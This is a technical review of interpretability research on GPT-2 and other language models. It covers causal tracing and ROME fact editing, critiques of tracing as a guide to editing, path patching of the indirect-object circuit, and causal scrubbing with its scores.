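To find facts that GPT-2 XL could recall, Meng and colleagues had it complete factual prompts and kept those where it generated the right object before any other capitalised word. They sampled 1,000 of these prompts and ran each with ten draws of noise. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points when calculated from the unrounded figures.

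The method works only if the model already gives the right answer a reasonable probability. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) applied it to six models of different sizes from the open Pythia family, with "Seattle" as the answer. Only the largest, with 12 billion parameters, gave a usable result, because the others assigned "Seattle" almost no probability even without noise.

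### Two sites in the network

The map for GPT-2 XL showed strong effects in two places. One was in the last layers at the last token of the prompt, which was expected because the model makes its prediction there.

The other, which was new, appeared at the last token of the subject's name (in "Space Needle", the fragment "le"), which can be several words before the prediction. Restoring a single hidden state there, at layer 15 of 48, raised the probability of the right answer by 8.7 percentage points on average, nearly half of the total effect. The best layer varied between facts. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective layer for each prompt, the probability rose to 19.5%, compared with about 17.2% when they always restored layer 15.

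A hidden state contains the outputs of all earlier layers, so this result alone doesn't show which components matter. Meng and colleagues therefore traced the MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer usually had a negligible effect, from which they inferred that the information builds up over many layers. They then restored ten layers at a time, from four below the chosen layer to five above it. At the last subject token, the effect of the MLP outputs peaked at 6.6 points with a window centred on layer 17, while attention reached only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, where restoring a window centred on layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5%.

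The 8.7 figure therefore comes from restoring one vector, while the 6.6 and 1.6 figures come from restoring ten together. A window of ten covers about a fifth of GPT-2 XL's layers, so it locates the effect less precisely, and restoring ten vectors together may have a different effect from the sum of restoring each one separately. Zhang and Nanda re-tested the windows, the noise and the choice of metric in 2023.

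Some prompts also depart from the averages, including several in the paper's appendix. In a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not the end of the name. In one about where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame". In a prompt about a musician's instrument, no part of the name was decisive, and the model seemed to predict the piano from the word "performing".

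### The frozen-MLP control and other kinds of noise

Meng and colleagues modified the restored run to test the role of the MLP layers without windows. They recorded the MLP outputs at the last subject token in the corrupted run. They then restored one clean hidden state at that token, as before, but held the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values so that the restored state could not change them. Any remaining effect had to reach the output by a path that did not depend on those MLP outputs changing.

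Freezing the MLP outputs removed the effect of clean states in the lowest layers but preserved most of the effect of those in higher layers. Freezing the attention outputs produced no such transition. This suggests that an early state identifies the subject but has an effect only after the middle MLP layers process it, while a later state already contains what those layers added. The result is stronger evidence for the MLP layers' role than the comparison of 6.6 with 1.6, because it shows that the early states' effect depends on those layers. However, the frozen values come from a noisy run, so any distortion from the noise also affects this control.

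Meng and colleagues also varied the noise itself:

- With a standard deviation of σ instead of 3σ, the total effect became so small that indirect effects were hard to make out.
- Noise drawn to match the actual mean and covariance of token embeddings gave smaller effects than the standard noise, but large enough to trace.
- Uniform noise between −3σ and 3σ also gave smaller but usable effects.
- Adding noise to the token after the subject as well weakened the effects somewhat, but they still peaked at the last subject token.

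The last of these variants rules out the possibility that the site stands out only because it is the last noisy position. But every variant used random noise, and none replaced the subject with another real one.

The same broad pattern appeared in two smaller versions of GPT-2 and in two models from the research group EleutherAI, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). In the EleutherAI models, attention in the first layers at the last subject token had a more visible effect than in GPT-2 XL, so the contrast between MLP and attention was less clear.

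### The storage hypothesis and ROME

From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLP layers take in a representation of the subject at the last token of its name and output stored properties of that subject. In this account, the outputs accumulate in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the sum to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that the order of the middle layers doesn't matter much, and that a model could store any fact equally well in any one of them.

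Causal tracing alters activations, so it could not fully test a hypothesis about how weights store facts. Meng and colleagues therefore tested the hypothesis by editing weights. If a middle MLP layer stores facts in the way they proposed, changing its weights should replace one fact with another. They called the editing method Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME.

An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. ROME treats W as a memory that turns a key vector into a value vector. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, the researcher first computes a key k by averaging the vectors that enter W at the last token of "Space Needle" when various short texts come before the name. The researcher then uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model predict "Paris" when the layer outputs v at that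 token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as the same kind of thing.

The last step writes the new pair into the weights. Let C be the (uncentred) covariance of keys, estimated from Wikipedia text:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the key for the Space Needle now retrieves the value for Paris. Of all the matrices that map k to v, the new one has the smallest squared error on the pairs already stored, provided that W was the best least-squares fit to them.

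To evaluate ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert. They edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, near the centre of the MLP effect, and tested 7,500 edits one at a time. ROME made the new answer more probable than the true one for 100% of the edited prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should leave alone, the true answer remained more probable 75.4% of the time, close to the unedited model's 78.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning of one MLP layer also reached 100% on the edited prompts, but only 87.9% on paraphrases and 40.4% on similar subjects.

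They then repeated the edit at many combinations of layer and token. Edits generalised best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. Causal tracing had identified the same region, so they concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

The match supports the hypothesis less strongly than it appears to. ROME searches for whatever value produces the new answer, so a successful edit shows that the layer can control the answer, but not that the old answer came from there. The comparison also used averages over many facts, so it doesn't show whether tracing a particular fact helps identify where to edit it.

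### Tracing as a guide to editing

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, examined whether causal tracing shows which layers to edit. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly, restoring five adjacent MLP layers at a time. For many facts, restoration had its largest effect outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit. Some facts peaked at layers 1 to 3 and others at layers 16 to 20. Editing layer 6 with ROME still almost always succeeded.

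For each fact, Hase and colleagues recorded the tracing effect at each layer, scaled so that 1 means full restoration, and took the largest value over all tokens. They then applied ROME to the fact at nine different layers and scored each edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

rewrite score = [P(new answer) after − P(new answer) before] / [1 − P(new answer) before]

Facts with stronger traces at a layer were generally not easier to edit there, as they should be if tracing shows where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers.

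They also used linear regression to measure how much of the variation in rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points to what the choice of layer explained.

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the 94.7% probably reflects the gap between the last layer and the others. Nearly all edits at the other layers succeeded, which left little variation for tracing to explain. On paraphrased prompts, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variation in ROME's success, but adding the tracing effect still contributed just 2.4 percentage points more.

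Inserting a false answer may have been the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so Hase and colleagues defined four other editing problems, some of them closer to what causal tracing does. They tried four methods on each problem: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning one layer, and fine-tuning five layers. The table uses their example, a prompt about the Autonomous University of Madrid that ends with "is located in". It gives the most that tracing added to the layer's explanatory power with any of the four methods.

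| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Largest gain from tracing, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gives when the subject is noisy | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely even when the subject is noisy | 3.2 |

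Tracing helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input and also aims to recover the right answer. Even there, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than using the trace to choose the layer.

The result held in checks including a second dataset, GPT-2 XL instead of GPT-J, ten-layer windows, and tracing effects from the last subject token only. It also held for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, for which knowing the location should have helped most. When Hase and colleagues located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of by tracing, the locations still did not predict which edits would work, so the problem is not specific to Gaussian noising.

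#### Two different questions

Hase and colleagues argued that causal tracing shows which representations carry information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Each layer adds to a shared residual stream, so an edit at one layer may override information that the model adds at another. They summarised this hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not conclude that tracing was wrong, and they credited it with drawing attention to the last subject token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

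This defence protects the tracing results but removes much of the support that ROME gave them. If an edit can succeed at a layer whether or not the fact was stored there, its success is not evidence of where the fact was stored. Hase and colleagues drew the same conclusion about the many other studies that had validated a location by intervening on it.

Their findings are partly compatible with the original hypothesis. If a model could store a fact equally well in any middle layer, then editing any of those layers should work, regardless of which one held the fact before. But ROME also scored highly at layers 1 and 25 of GPT-J's 28, well outside the middle. The two papers also cite the same 2021 study of BERT for opposite claims about whether layers are interchangeable. Meng and colleagues cite it as showing that exchanging layers changes a model's behaviour very little, while Hase and colleagues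 cite it as showing that arbitrary swaps do great damage.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Causal tracing remained in wide use. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) describes it as a central framework for interpretability and knowledge editing. Later experiments have mostly supported the conclusion of Hase and colleagues that it is a poor, though not useless, way to choose a layer to edit.

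Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, compared the layer that tracing selects with the single layer that works best across a whole dataset. On WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, edits to GPT-2 XL had an accuracy of 0.689 at the traced layer and 0.826 at the best fixed layer. For Gemma3-12B, a newer model from Google, accuracy was 0.682 and 0.854. These gaps overstate the advantage of the best fixed layer, because the researchers chose it using the test data. When they instead used gradients to choose a layer on separate data, accuracy for GPT-2 XL was 0.748. On CounterFact, accuracy was 0.959 at the layer chosen with gradients and 0.942 at the traced layer. Tracing did better than choosing layers at random.

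Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated the tracing procedure on two ordinary language models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and on two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words using the text on both sides. They found the early MLP site at the last subject token in all four. In an ordinary language model, that token is the first position with access to the subject's whole name. This can't fully explain why the token stands out, because every position in a diffusion model has access to the whole name. LLaDA is better evidence than Dream because its developers trained it from scratch, while Dream started from Qwen2.5's weights. The effects in both diffusion models were weaker and more spread out.

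Park and Jo also compared tracing effects with editing success at each layer. The rank correlation across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits still worked far beyond the layers that tracing identified. Like Meng and colleagues, Park and Jo averaged over facts, so the high correlation in LLaDA doesn't contradict the near-zero correlations that Hase and colleagues found across individual facts.

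Causal tracing can also point to different layers for the same fact when the prompt is reworded. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL using three phrasings, which led to layers 16, 12 and 20. They used only a few hand-picked prompts, but if the pattern is general, a single trace can't identify the one layer where a model stores a fact.

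Benz and colleagues also looked inside the model after a ROME edit. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". They converted the hidden state at each layer into token scores and found that "South" became the top token only at layer 42. After an edit at layer 17 to change the answer to Germany, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. If ROME had replaced the stored birthplace, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. Its early appearance fits Hase and colleagues' suggestion that an edit overrides the original fact without replacing it.

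Other work has tested the same inference on behaviours besides factual recall. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) optimised the edit at each location, so that a poorly designed edit could not make a location look unimportant. In one example where editing seemed to be strong evidence for a proposed location, the best edits at random locations could work just as well.

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied plus and minus signs that language models get wrong in the middle of a calculation. They located the errors by converting hidden states into token scores and measuring each layer's direct contribution to those scores, rather than by causal tracing. In all five models, the wrong sign usually emerged in the last quarter of the network. They then tried to correct it by subtracting a "sign direction" from the residual stream,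 which reversed between 4% and 93% of the errors, depending on the model and the kind of problem. This almost always failed in Microsoft's Phi-4, even though its errors were among the most clearly localised. About 15 of Phi-4's layers wrote the same sign redundantly, and its preference for that sign was several times stronger than in the other models.

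## Path patching and the indirect-object circuit, 2022 to 2023

Causal tracing showed where information about a subject was located in GPT-2 XL, but not how the model's parts passed it to one another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, introduced path patching to trace one behaviour through GPT-2 small from output back to input. The researchers used it to find a circuit of 26 attention heads that performs most of a simple grammatical task.

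### The task and its corrupted prompts

In the indirect object identification task, the model is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, and John, the subject, appears twice. A short algorithm solves the task by finding all the names, discarding any that is repeated, and outputting the one that remains.

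Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, using 100 first names and a list of 20 common words for places and objects. Every name, place and object was a single token, so positions lined up across prompts. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1. The average probability of the indirect object was only 49% because the model also assigned probability to words other than the two names, which the logit difference excludes. A component that makes names in general more likely raises both logits equally and leaves the difference unchanged, so the metric measures only the choice between Mary and John.

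The corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". The grammar was the same, but no name was repeated and no single person was the obvious recipient.

These prompts also supplied the averages for mean ablation. The researchers rejected zero ablation because later layers may rely on a component's average output and because the results were noisy. When they first averaged over ordinary prompts from the task, removing the heads that detect the repeated name seemed to do little harm, because the average still contained the information that some name was repeated, though not which one. Averaging over prompts with three different names removes that information too. They averaged within each template because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. Miller and colleagues note that this left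 only about seven examples for each average.

### How path patching works

Ordinary activation patching measures a head's total effect on the output, including its effect through other heads. Suppose head A adds 1 to the logit difference directly and another 2 by steering head B towards the right name. Noising head A lowers the logit difference by 3, but this total doesn't show that head B is involved. Path patching measures the direct and indirect effects separately.

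The researcher chooses a sender, which is one attention head, and a set of receivers. A receiver can be the final residual stream or one of the three inputs to a later head: its queries, keys or values. The match between queries and keys sets the head's attention weights, and the values are the content that it copies. Path patching takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the activations.
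2. Run it on the original prompt and save the activations.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, but overwrite the sender with its value from the corrupted prompt and freeze every other head at its value from the original prompt. Recompute the MLP layers and the rescaling steps, and record the value that each receiver would now take.
4. Run it on the original prompt once more, write the recorded values into the receivers, and recompute everything that comes after them.

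The drop in logit difference between the second and fourth runs measures how much the route from sender to receivers matters. Freezing the heads in the third run blocks every route that passes through another attention head but leaves routes through MLP layers open, so a "direct" effect can include whatever those layers do to the sender's output. This form of path patching is a kind of noising. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

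### Tracing the circuit backwards

The search started with the final residual stream as the receiver and each head in turn as the sender. Only a few heads, all in the last layers, had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number first, then head number, both counted from zero) sharply lowered the logit difference, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

The first three are the Name Mover Heads. At the last token of the prompt, they give the indirect object an average attention of 0.59, and the more attention they give a name, the more they raise its logit. To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer and passed it through each head's weights, as if the head attended only to that name. The name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than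 20% for an average head. This evidence is independent of the patching results because it comes from the weights and uses no corrupted prompt.

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to names in the same way as the Name Mover Heads but lower the logit of whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues called them Negative Name Mover Heads and speculated that they make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

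#### What steers the Name Movers

The researchers next investigated why the Name Movers attend to Mary rather than John. The Name Movers' values seemed only to copy names, and their keys at Mary's position probably held little about the task, since Mary appears before the model has read the second "John". The researchers therefore used path patching with the Name Movers' queries as receivers, which identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Patching all four together moved the Name Movers' attention from Mary towards the first "John", so the researchers named them S-Inhibition Heads, with S for subject.

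These heads attend mostly to the second "John", and they could steer attention away from John by sending either his name or his position. To separate the two signals, the researchers went back to ordinary activation patching. They patched the outputs of all four heads into the original run from prompts with random names, with the first two names swapped, or with the roles of subject and indirect object exchanged. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

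| Name signal | Original position signal | Inverted position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

With both signals inverted, the model favoured John almost as strongly as it had favoured Mary. Wang and colleagues summarised the table with a formula in which p is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, random or inverted name signal:

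logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

The mean error is 7% of the original logit difference. The formula underestimates all six measured values by 0.14 to 0.45, so adding a small constant would have improved the fit. The position signal has more than twice the weight of the name signal. It seems to encode relative position, because the logit difference stayed the same after patching from prompts with a longer opening but the same distance between the two mentions of John.

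#### Where the position signal comes from

The S-Inhibition Heads do not attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Path patching into their values identified four heads that act at the second "John". Two of them, called Duplicate Token Heads, attend back to the first "John". The other two attend to the word just after it, as induction heads typically do.

Elhage and colleagues had described induction heads in 2021. When a text contains A followed by B and later A again, an induction head attends from the second A to B and makes B more likely as the next word. It depends on a previous token head in an earlier layer, which records at B's position that the preceding token was A. Path patching with the induction heads' keys as receivers identified two previous token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. These two attended to the previous token more strongly than any other heads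 in the model on repeated sequences of random tokens, so this behaviour isn't specific to sentences about Mary and John.

The circuit's induction heads, like its Duplicate Token Heads, passed on a pointer to where John had appeared before, rather than predicting the next word. Patching altered position signals into the outputs of both kinds of head lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-Inhibition Heads did. Changing the repeated name while keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce this pointer, and they left out some checks of the weights for lack of time.

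The search through the S-Inhibition Heads' keys added three more heads with similar but less distinct attention patterns. The full circuit has seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record the subject's name at the following word |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second mention of the subject to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second mention to the word after the first |
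| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the Name Movers away from the subject |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the indirect object to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the Name Movers are missing |

These are the 26 heads in the 2022 preprint of *Interpretability in the Wild*. The abstract on the website of ICLR, which published the paper in 2023, gives 28 heads in the same number of classes.

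### The backup heads

Wang and colleagues discovered the last class unexpectedly, while checking whether they had found all the Name Movers. They had noticed that each kind of head existed in several copies, so they knocked out the three Name Movers they knew about. The logit difference fell by only 5%. When they repeated the path patching with those three heads missing, heads that had previously made a slight positive contribution were now the main contributors, and one of the Negative Name Movers, 10.7, now raised the logit difference.

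They labelled eight of these heads Backup Name Movers, choosing those that belonged to no other class and had an effect above an arbitrary threshold of 2%. Four of the eight behave much like Name Movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mostly to the subject. The researchers guessed that the backups result from dropout, a training technique that disables random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them, but they did not test this. Researchers were still re-analysing the circuit's heads in 2026.

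The backup heads make ablation results harder to interpret. If Wang and colleagues had begun by knocking out the Name Movers, the 5% drop would have suggested that these heads hardly mattered. Path patching revealed their role because it froze the other heads, which kept the backups from responding. It measured what the Name Movers contribute in a normal run, while the knockout measured how well the model performs without them.

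### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Because a circuit can work while missing parts the model uses, Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria. Let M be the full model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when mean ablation removes every head outside C. C∖K is the circuit without a set of heads K.

A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the model, so that this gap is small:

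|F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's 3.56, which gives the circuit 87% of the model's performance.

A circuit is complete if it also matches the model when both lose the same heads. For every subset K of the circuit, this gap should be small:

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

Faithfulness isn't enough, because a faithful circuit can leave out mechanisms that the model could also use. If a model has two identical mechanisms, either of which can do the whole task, a circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful. But when the researcher removes that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails, while the model can still do the task with the other.

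A circuit is minimal if every head in it matters in at least one setting. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit for which this change is large:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

#### How the circuit did

The circuit has too many subsets to test them all. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found small completeness gaps. Then they searched greedily, adding heads one at a time to K, the set of removed heads, to make the gap as large as possible. This produced gaps between the circuit and the model of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One of the sets contained two Name Movers, two induction heads and a Previous Token Head. Because the sets mixed heads from several classes, it was hard to tell from them what the circuit was missing.

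All 26 heads passed the minimality test, but the test was easy to pass. Researchers could choose separately for each head which other heads to remove first (the set K), and removing the head then had to change the logit difference by only 1% of its original value. Removing backup head 9.0, for instance, lowered the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41, after all the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers and most of the other backups had been removed. The test also used the absolute value of the change, so a head could pass even if removing it raised the logit difference. Removing 9.6 after the other two Name Movers raised it from 1.91 to 2.11.

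Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup heads, the Negative Name Movers and the three less distinct heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit is the better explanation, even though it omits heads known to affect the output. It was less complete than the full circuit when tested by removing random sets or whole classes of heads, but the two did about equally badly under the greedy search.

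The 87% also depends on parts of the model outside the 26 heads, because the researchers left all the MLP layers in place during these tests. Knocking out the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference, and knocking out all the others together brought it to −1.1. Miller and colleagues also point out that the circuit is defined by connections between heads, but the test ablated whole heads. Two heads in the circuit could therefore exchange information along a connection the circuit does not include.

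#### Beyond the original prompts

Knowing the circuit helped predict a failure. If the model finds the indirect object by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The model ranked John, the wrong name, above Mary 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the logit difference fell to 1.23. When the added sentence repeated John's name instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

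The same result also suggests that the three-step algorithm is incomplete. When both names are repeated, the algorithm discards both and has no name left to output, yet the model still preferred Mary more than three-quarters of the time. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) objects more broadly that an explanation covering only a narrow set of prompt formats offers limited insight into the full model.

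Evidence from another task suggests that the heads have a more general role. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that a task about coloured objects shared about 78% of its most important heads with the indirect-object task. Some parts of the indirect-object circuit were inactive on the coloured-objects task. Intervening to make them behave as they do in the original circuit raised accuracy on the new task from 49.6% to 93.7%.

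### Causal scrubbing

The three criteria test which heads belong in a circuit, but not what those heads do. The circuit would still score 87% if the S-Inhibition Heads sent a signal other than a name and a position. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, proposed a way to test both parts of an explanation at once.

In causal scrubbing, the researcher writes an explanation of the model's behavior as a small graph of meaningful steps and matches each step to a part of the model. The explanation implies that certain activations are interchangeable, so the researcher swaps them to see whether the model still works.

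Suppose a model reads three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it checks whether the first or the second is greater than 3. Part A does the first check, part B does the second, and part D combines the results. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass the first check, so A's activation on one input should work equally well in a run on the other. B's activations are not interchangeable, because 6 passes the second check and 0 fails it. If part C plays no role in the hypothesis, its activation can come from any input.

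The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards. For each part that the hypothesis includes, it draws a random input that gives the corresponding step the same value as the original input does. It then repeats this with new random inputs for the parts that feed into that one, until it reaches the input layer. Parts outside the hypothesis get activations from an unrelated input. One run can therefore mix activations from dozens of inputs, and in the worst case computation grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

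Redwood Research chose resample ablation over zero or mean ablation because calling a part of a model unimportant usually means that its activation contains no information relevant to the behaviour, rather than that the model could do without any activation there. Resample ablation replaces the activation with one from a random input, which has all the usual properties of that part's activations but no connection to the right answer on the current input.

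To score a hypothesis, the researchers compared the model's loss after scrubbing with two reference points:

loss recovered = [loss(baseline) − loss(scrubbed)] / [loss(baseline) − loss(original)]

They first tested a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, for which they already had a proposed explanation. Measured against a baseline with shuffled labels, two partial versions of the explanation recovered 88% and 84% of the loss, and the full version recovered 72%. A more specific explanation permits more swaps, so each added claim gives the test another chance to expose an error.

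#### Refining an explanation of induction

The standard account of induction heads did much worse. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested it on a two-layer attention-only transformer with one previous token head and two induction heads. The hypothesis was that an induction head's queries and values depend only on the embedding of the token at the relevant position, and its keys only on the previous token head. Replacing the induction heads' output with their output on another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. Each hypothesis's score is the share of this increase that it avoided.

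| Hypothesis | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds other first-layer heads, with average attention | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Uses the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Treats three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

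The first row shows why it matters to test a whole explanation together. Two of its three parts score reasonably well alone, but the whole explanation recovers only 35%. The researchers preferred the last version to the one that scored 91% because the last version makes more specific claims about the first-layer heads and so permits more extreme swaps. The final explanation included information from several tokens and many first-layer heads, and the simple account of two cooperating heads described only part of it.

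#### Scrubbing the indirect-object circuit

Alexandre Variengien, a co-author of the circuit paper, applied the same test to the paper's explanation. Using 100 prompts, Variengien left all MLP layers unrestricted but scrubbed every path through attention heads that was not in the circuit. The model kept 50% of its logit difference, compared with 87% in the faithfulness test. In a stricter version that also limited the paths through MLP layers, it kept 22%. In the first version, the logit difference had a mean of 1.854 and a standard deviation of 2.127 across prompts, so the scrubbed model probably preferred the wrong name on many of them.

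Variengien suggested that the gap between 87% and 50% arose because resample ablation disrupts this model more than mean ablation does, and because causal scrubbing removes individual paths, whereas the faithfulness test removed whole heads. He concluded that the explanation was worse than the faithfulness score had led him to think, but that the result did not seriously undermine the paper's claims. He guessed that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, and that many other paths also matter but are hard to describe briefly.

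Changing the test thus lowered the score for essentially the same circuit from 87% to 22%, and it was unclear what score should count as good. A few months after publication, one *Causal Scrubbing* author wrote that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret the method's percentages. He could not tell whether a low score meant that an explanation was mostly right but missing small factors, or basically wrong. He proposed judging explanations by how useful they were for other tasks, such as finding inputs on which a model fails.

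Causal scrubbing can also wrongly accept an explanation that leaves out something important. Redwood Research gives the Negative Name Movers as an example. These heads only hurt performance on prompts where copying the name is correct, so an explanation that omits them can seem to account for more of the performance than it does. The 13-head circuit, with its smaller faithfulness gap, is one such explanation. The method also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

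Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later said the work's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to abandon interpretability research within months. In his view, one reason few others adopted the test was that it made their explanations look bad. Another participant in the discussion replied that researchers had used it with some success on very small models, including one trained on modular arithmetic, where the existing explanation held up well.

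### Hypotheses made of paths

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) turned path patching into a simpler test of this kind. A hypothesis lists the paths through the network that matter for a behaviour, without claiming what any part computes. All other paths count as unimportant. The test feeds a different input into all the unimportant paths and checks whether the output stays the same. Vig and colleagues had instead altered the part they thought important and looked for a change in the output.

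To give different paths different inputs, the method first copies the network's graph into a tree. Consider a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a residual stream:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times on the right, once for each path from input to output. Wherever several later parts use the same result, the method gives each of them its own copy, so that each path gets its own input:

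G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If all four inputs are the same, nothing has changed. To test whether f₁ uses f₀'s output, the researcher changes only x₃. Ordinary patching of f₀ would also change x₁, which would mix two effects.

Let G_H(r, c) be the network's output when the important paths receive the reference input r and the unimportant ones a counterfactual input c. Let δ be a measure of the difference between two outputs. The average unexplained effect is then:

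AUE = average of δ(G(r), G_H(r, c))

A value of zero means that the hypothesis accounts for the behaviour completely on the inputs tested. For comparison, the average total effect (ATE) is the same quantity when the whole network receives c:

ATE = average of δ(G(r), G(c))

proportion explained = 1 − AUE / ATE

The proportion is 100% if every path counts as important and can fall below 0% for a bad hypothesis.

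The average unexplained effect compares the circuit's output with the full model's on each input before averaging, whereas Wang and colleagues' faithfulness score compares only the averages. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on each of two prompts, while a circuit gives 1 on the first and 6 on the second. The model and the circuit both average 3.5, so the circuit is perfectly faithful by the 2022 definition, even though the average absolute difference between them is 2.5. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues pointed out this weakness in the faithfulness score.

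#### Induction heads again

"Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching" (2023) tested the standard account of induction on a model of the same design as the one in the causal scrubbing study. It measured the absolute change in loss on every token of ordinary web text, with a baseline in which the two induction heads received input from another text. The account explained 64.1% of the effect when its claim about values was tested alone, 48.7% for queries, 53.3% for keys, and 28.2% for all three together. The causal scrubbing study had found 35% for much the same hypothesis, but the two figures are not directly comparable because that study used only tokens where induction was likely to help and compared average losses.

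They then added paths in stages. First they let the first-layer heads pass on information from the current token, and for keys also from the previous token, which raised the proportion explained to 48.6%. Then they let the heads match a sequence of three tokens instead of one, which raised it to 55.2%.

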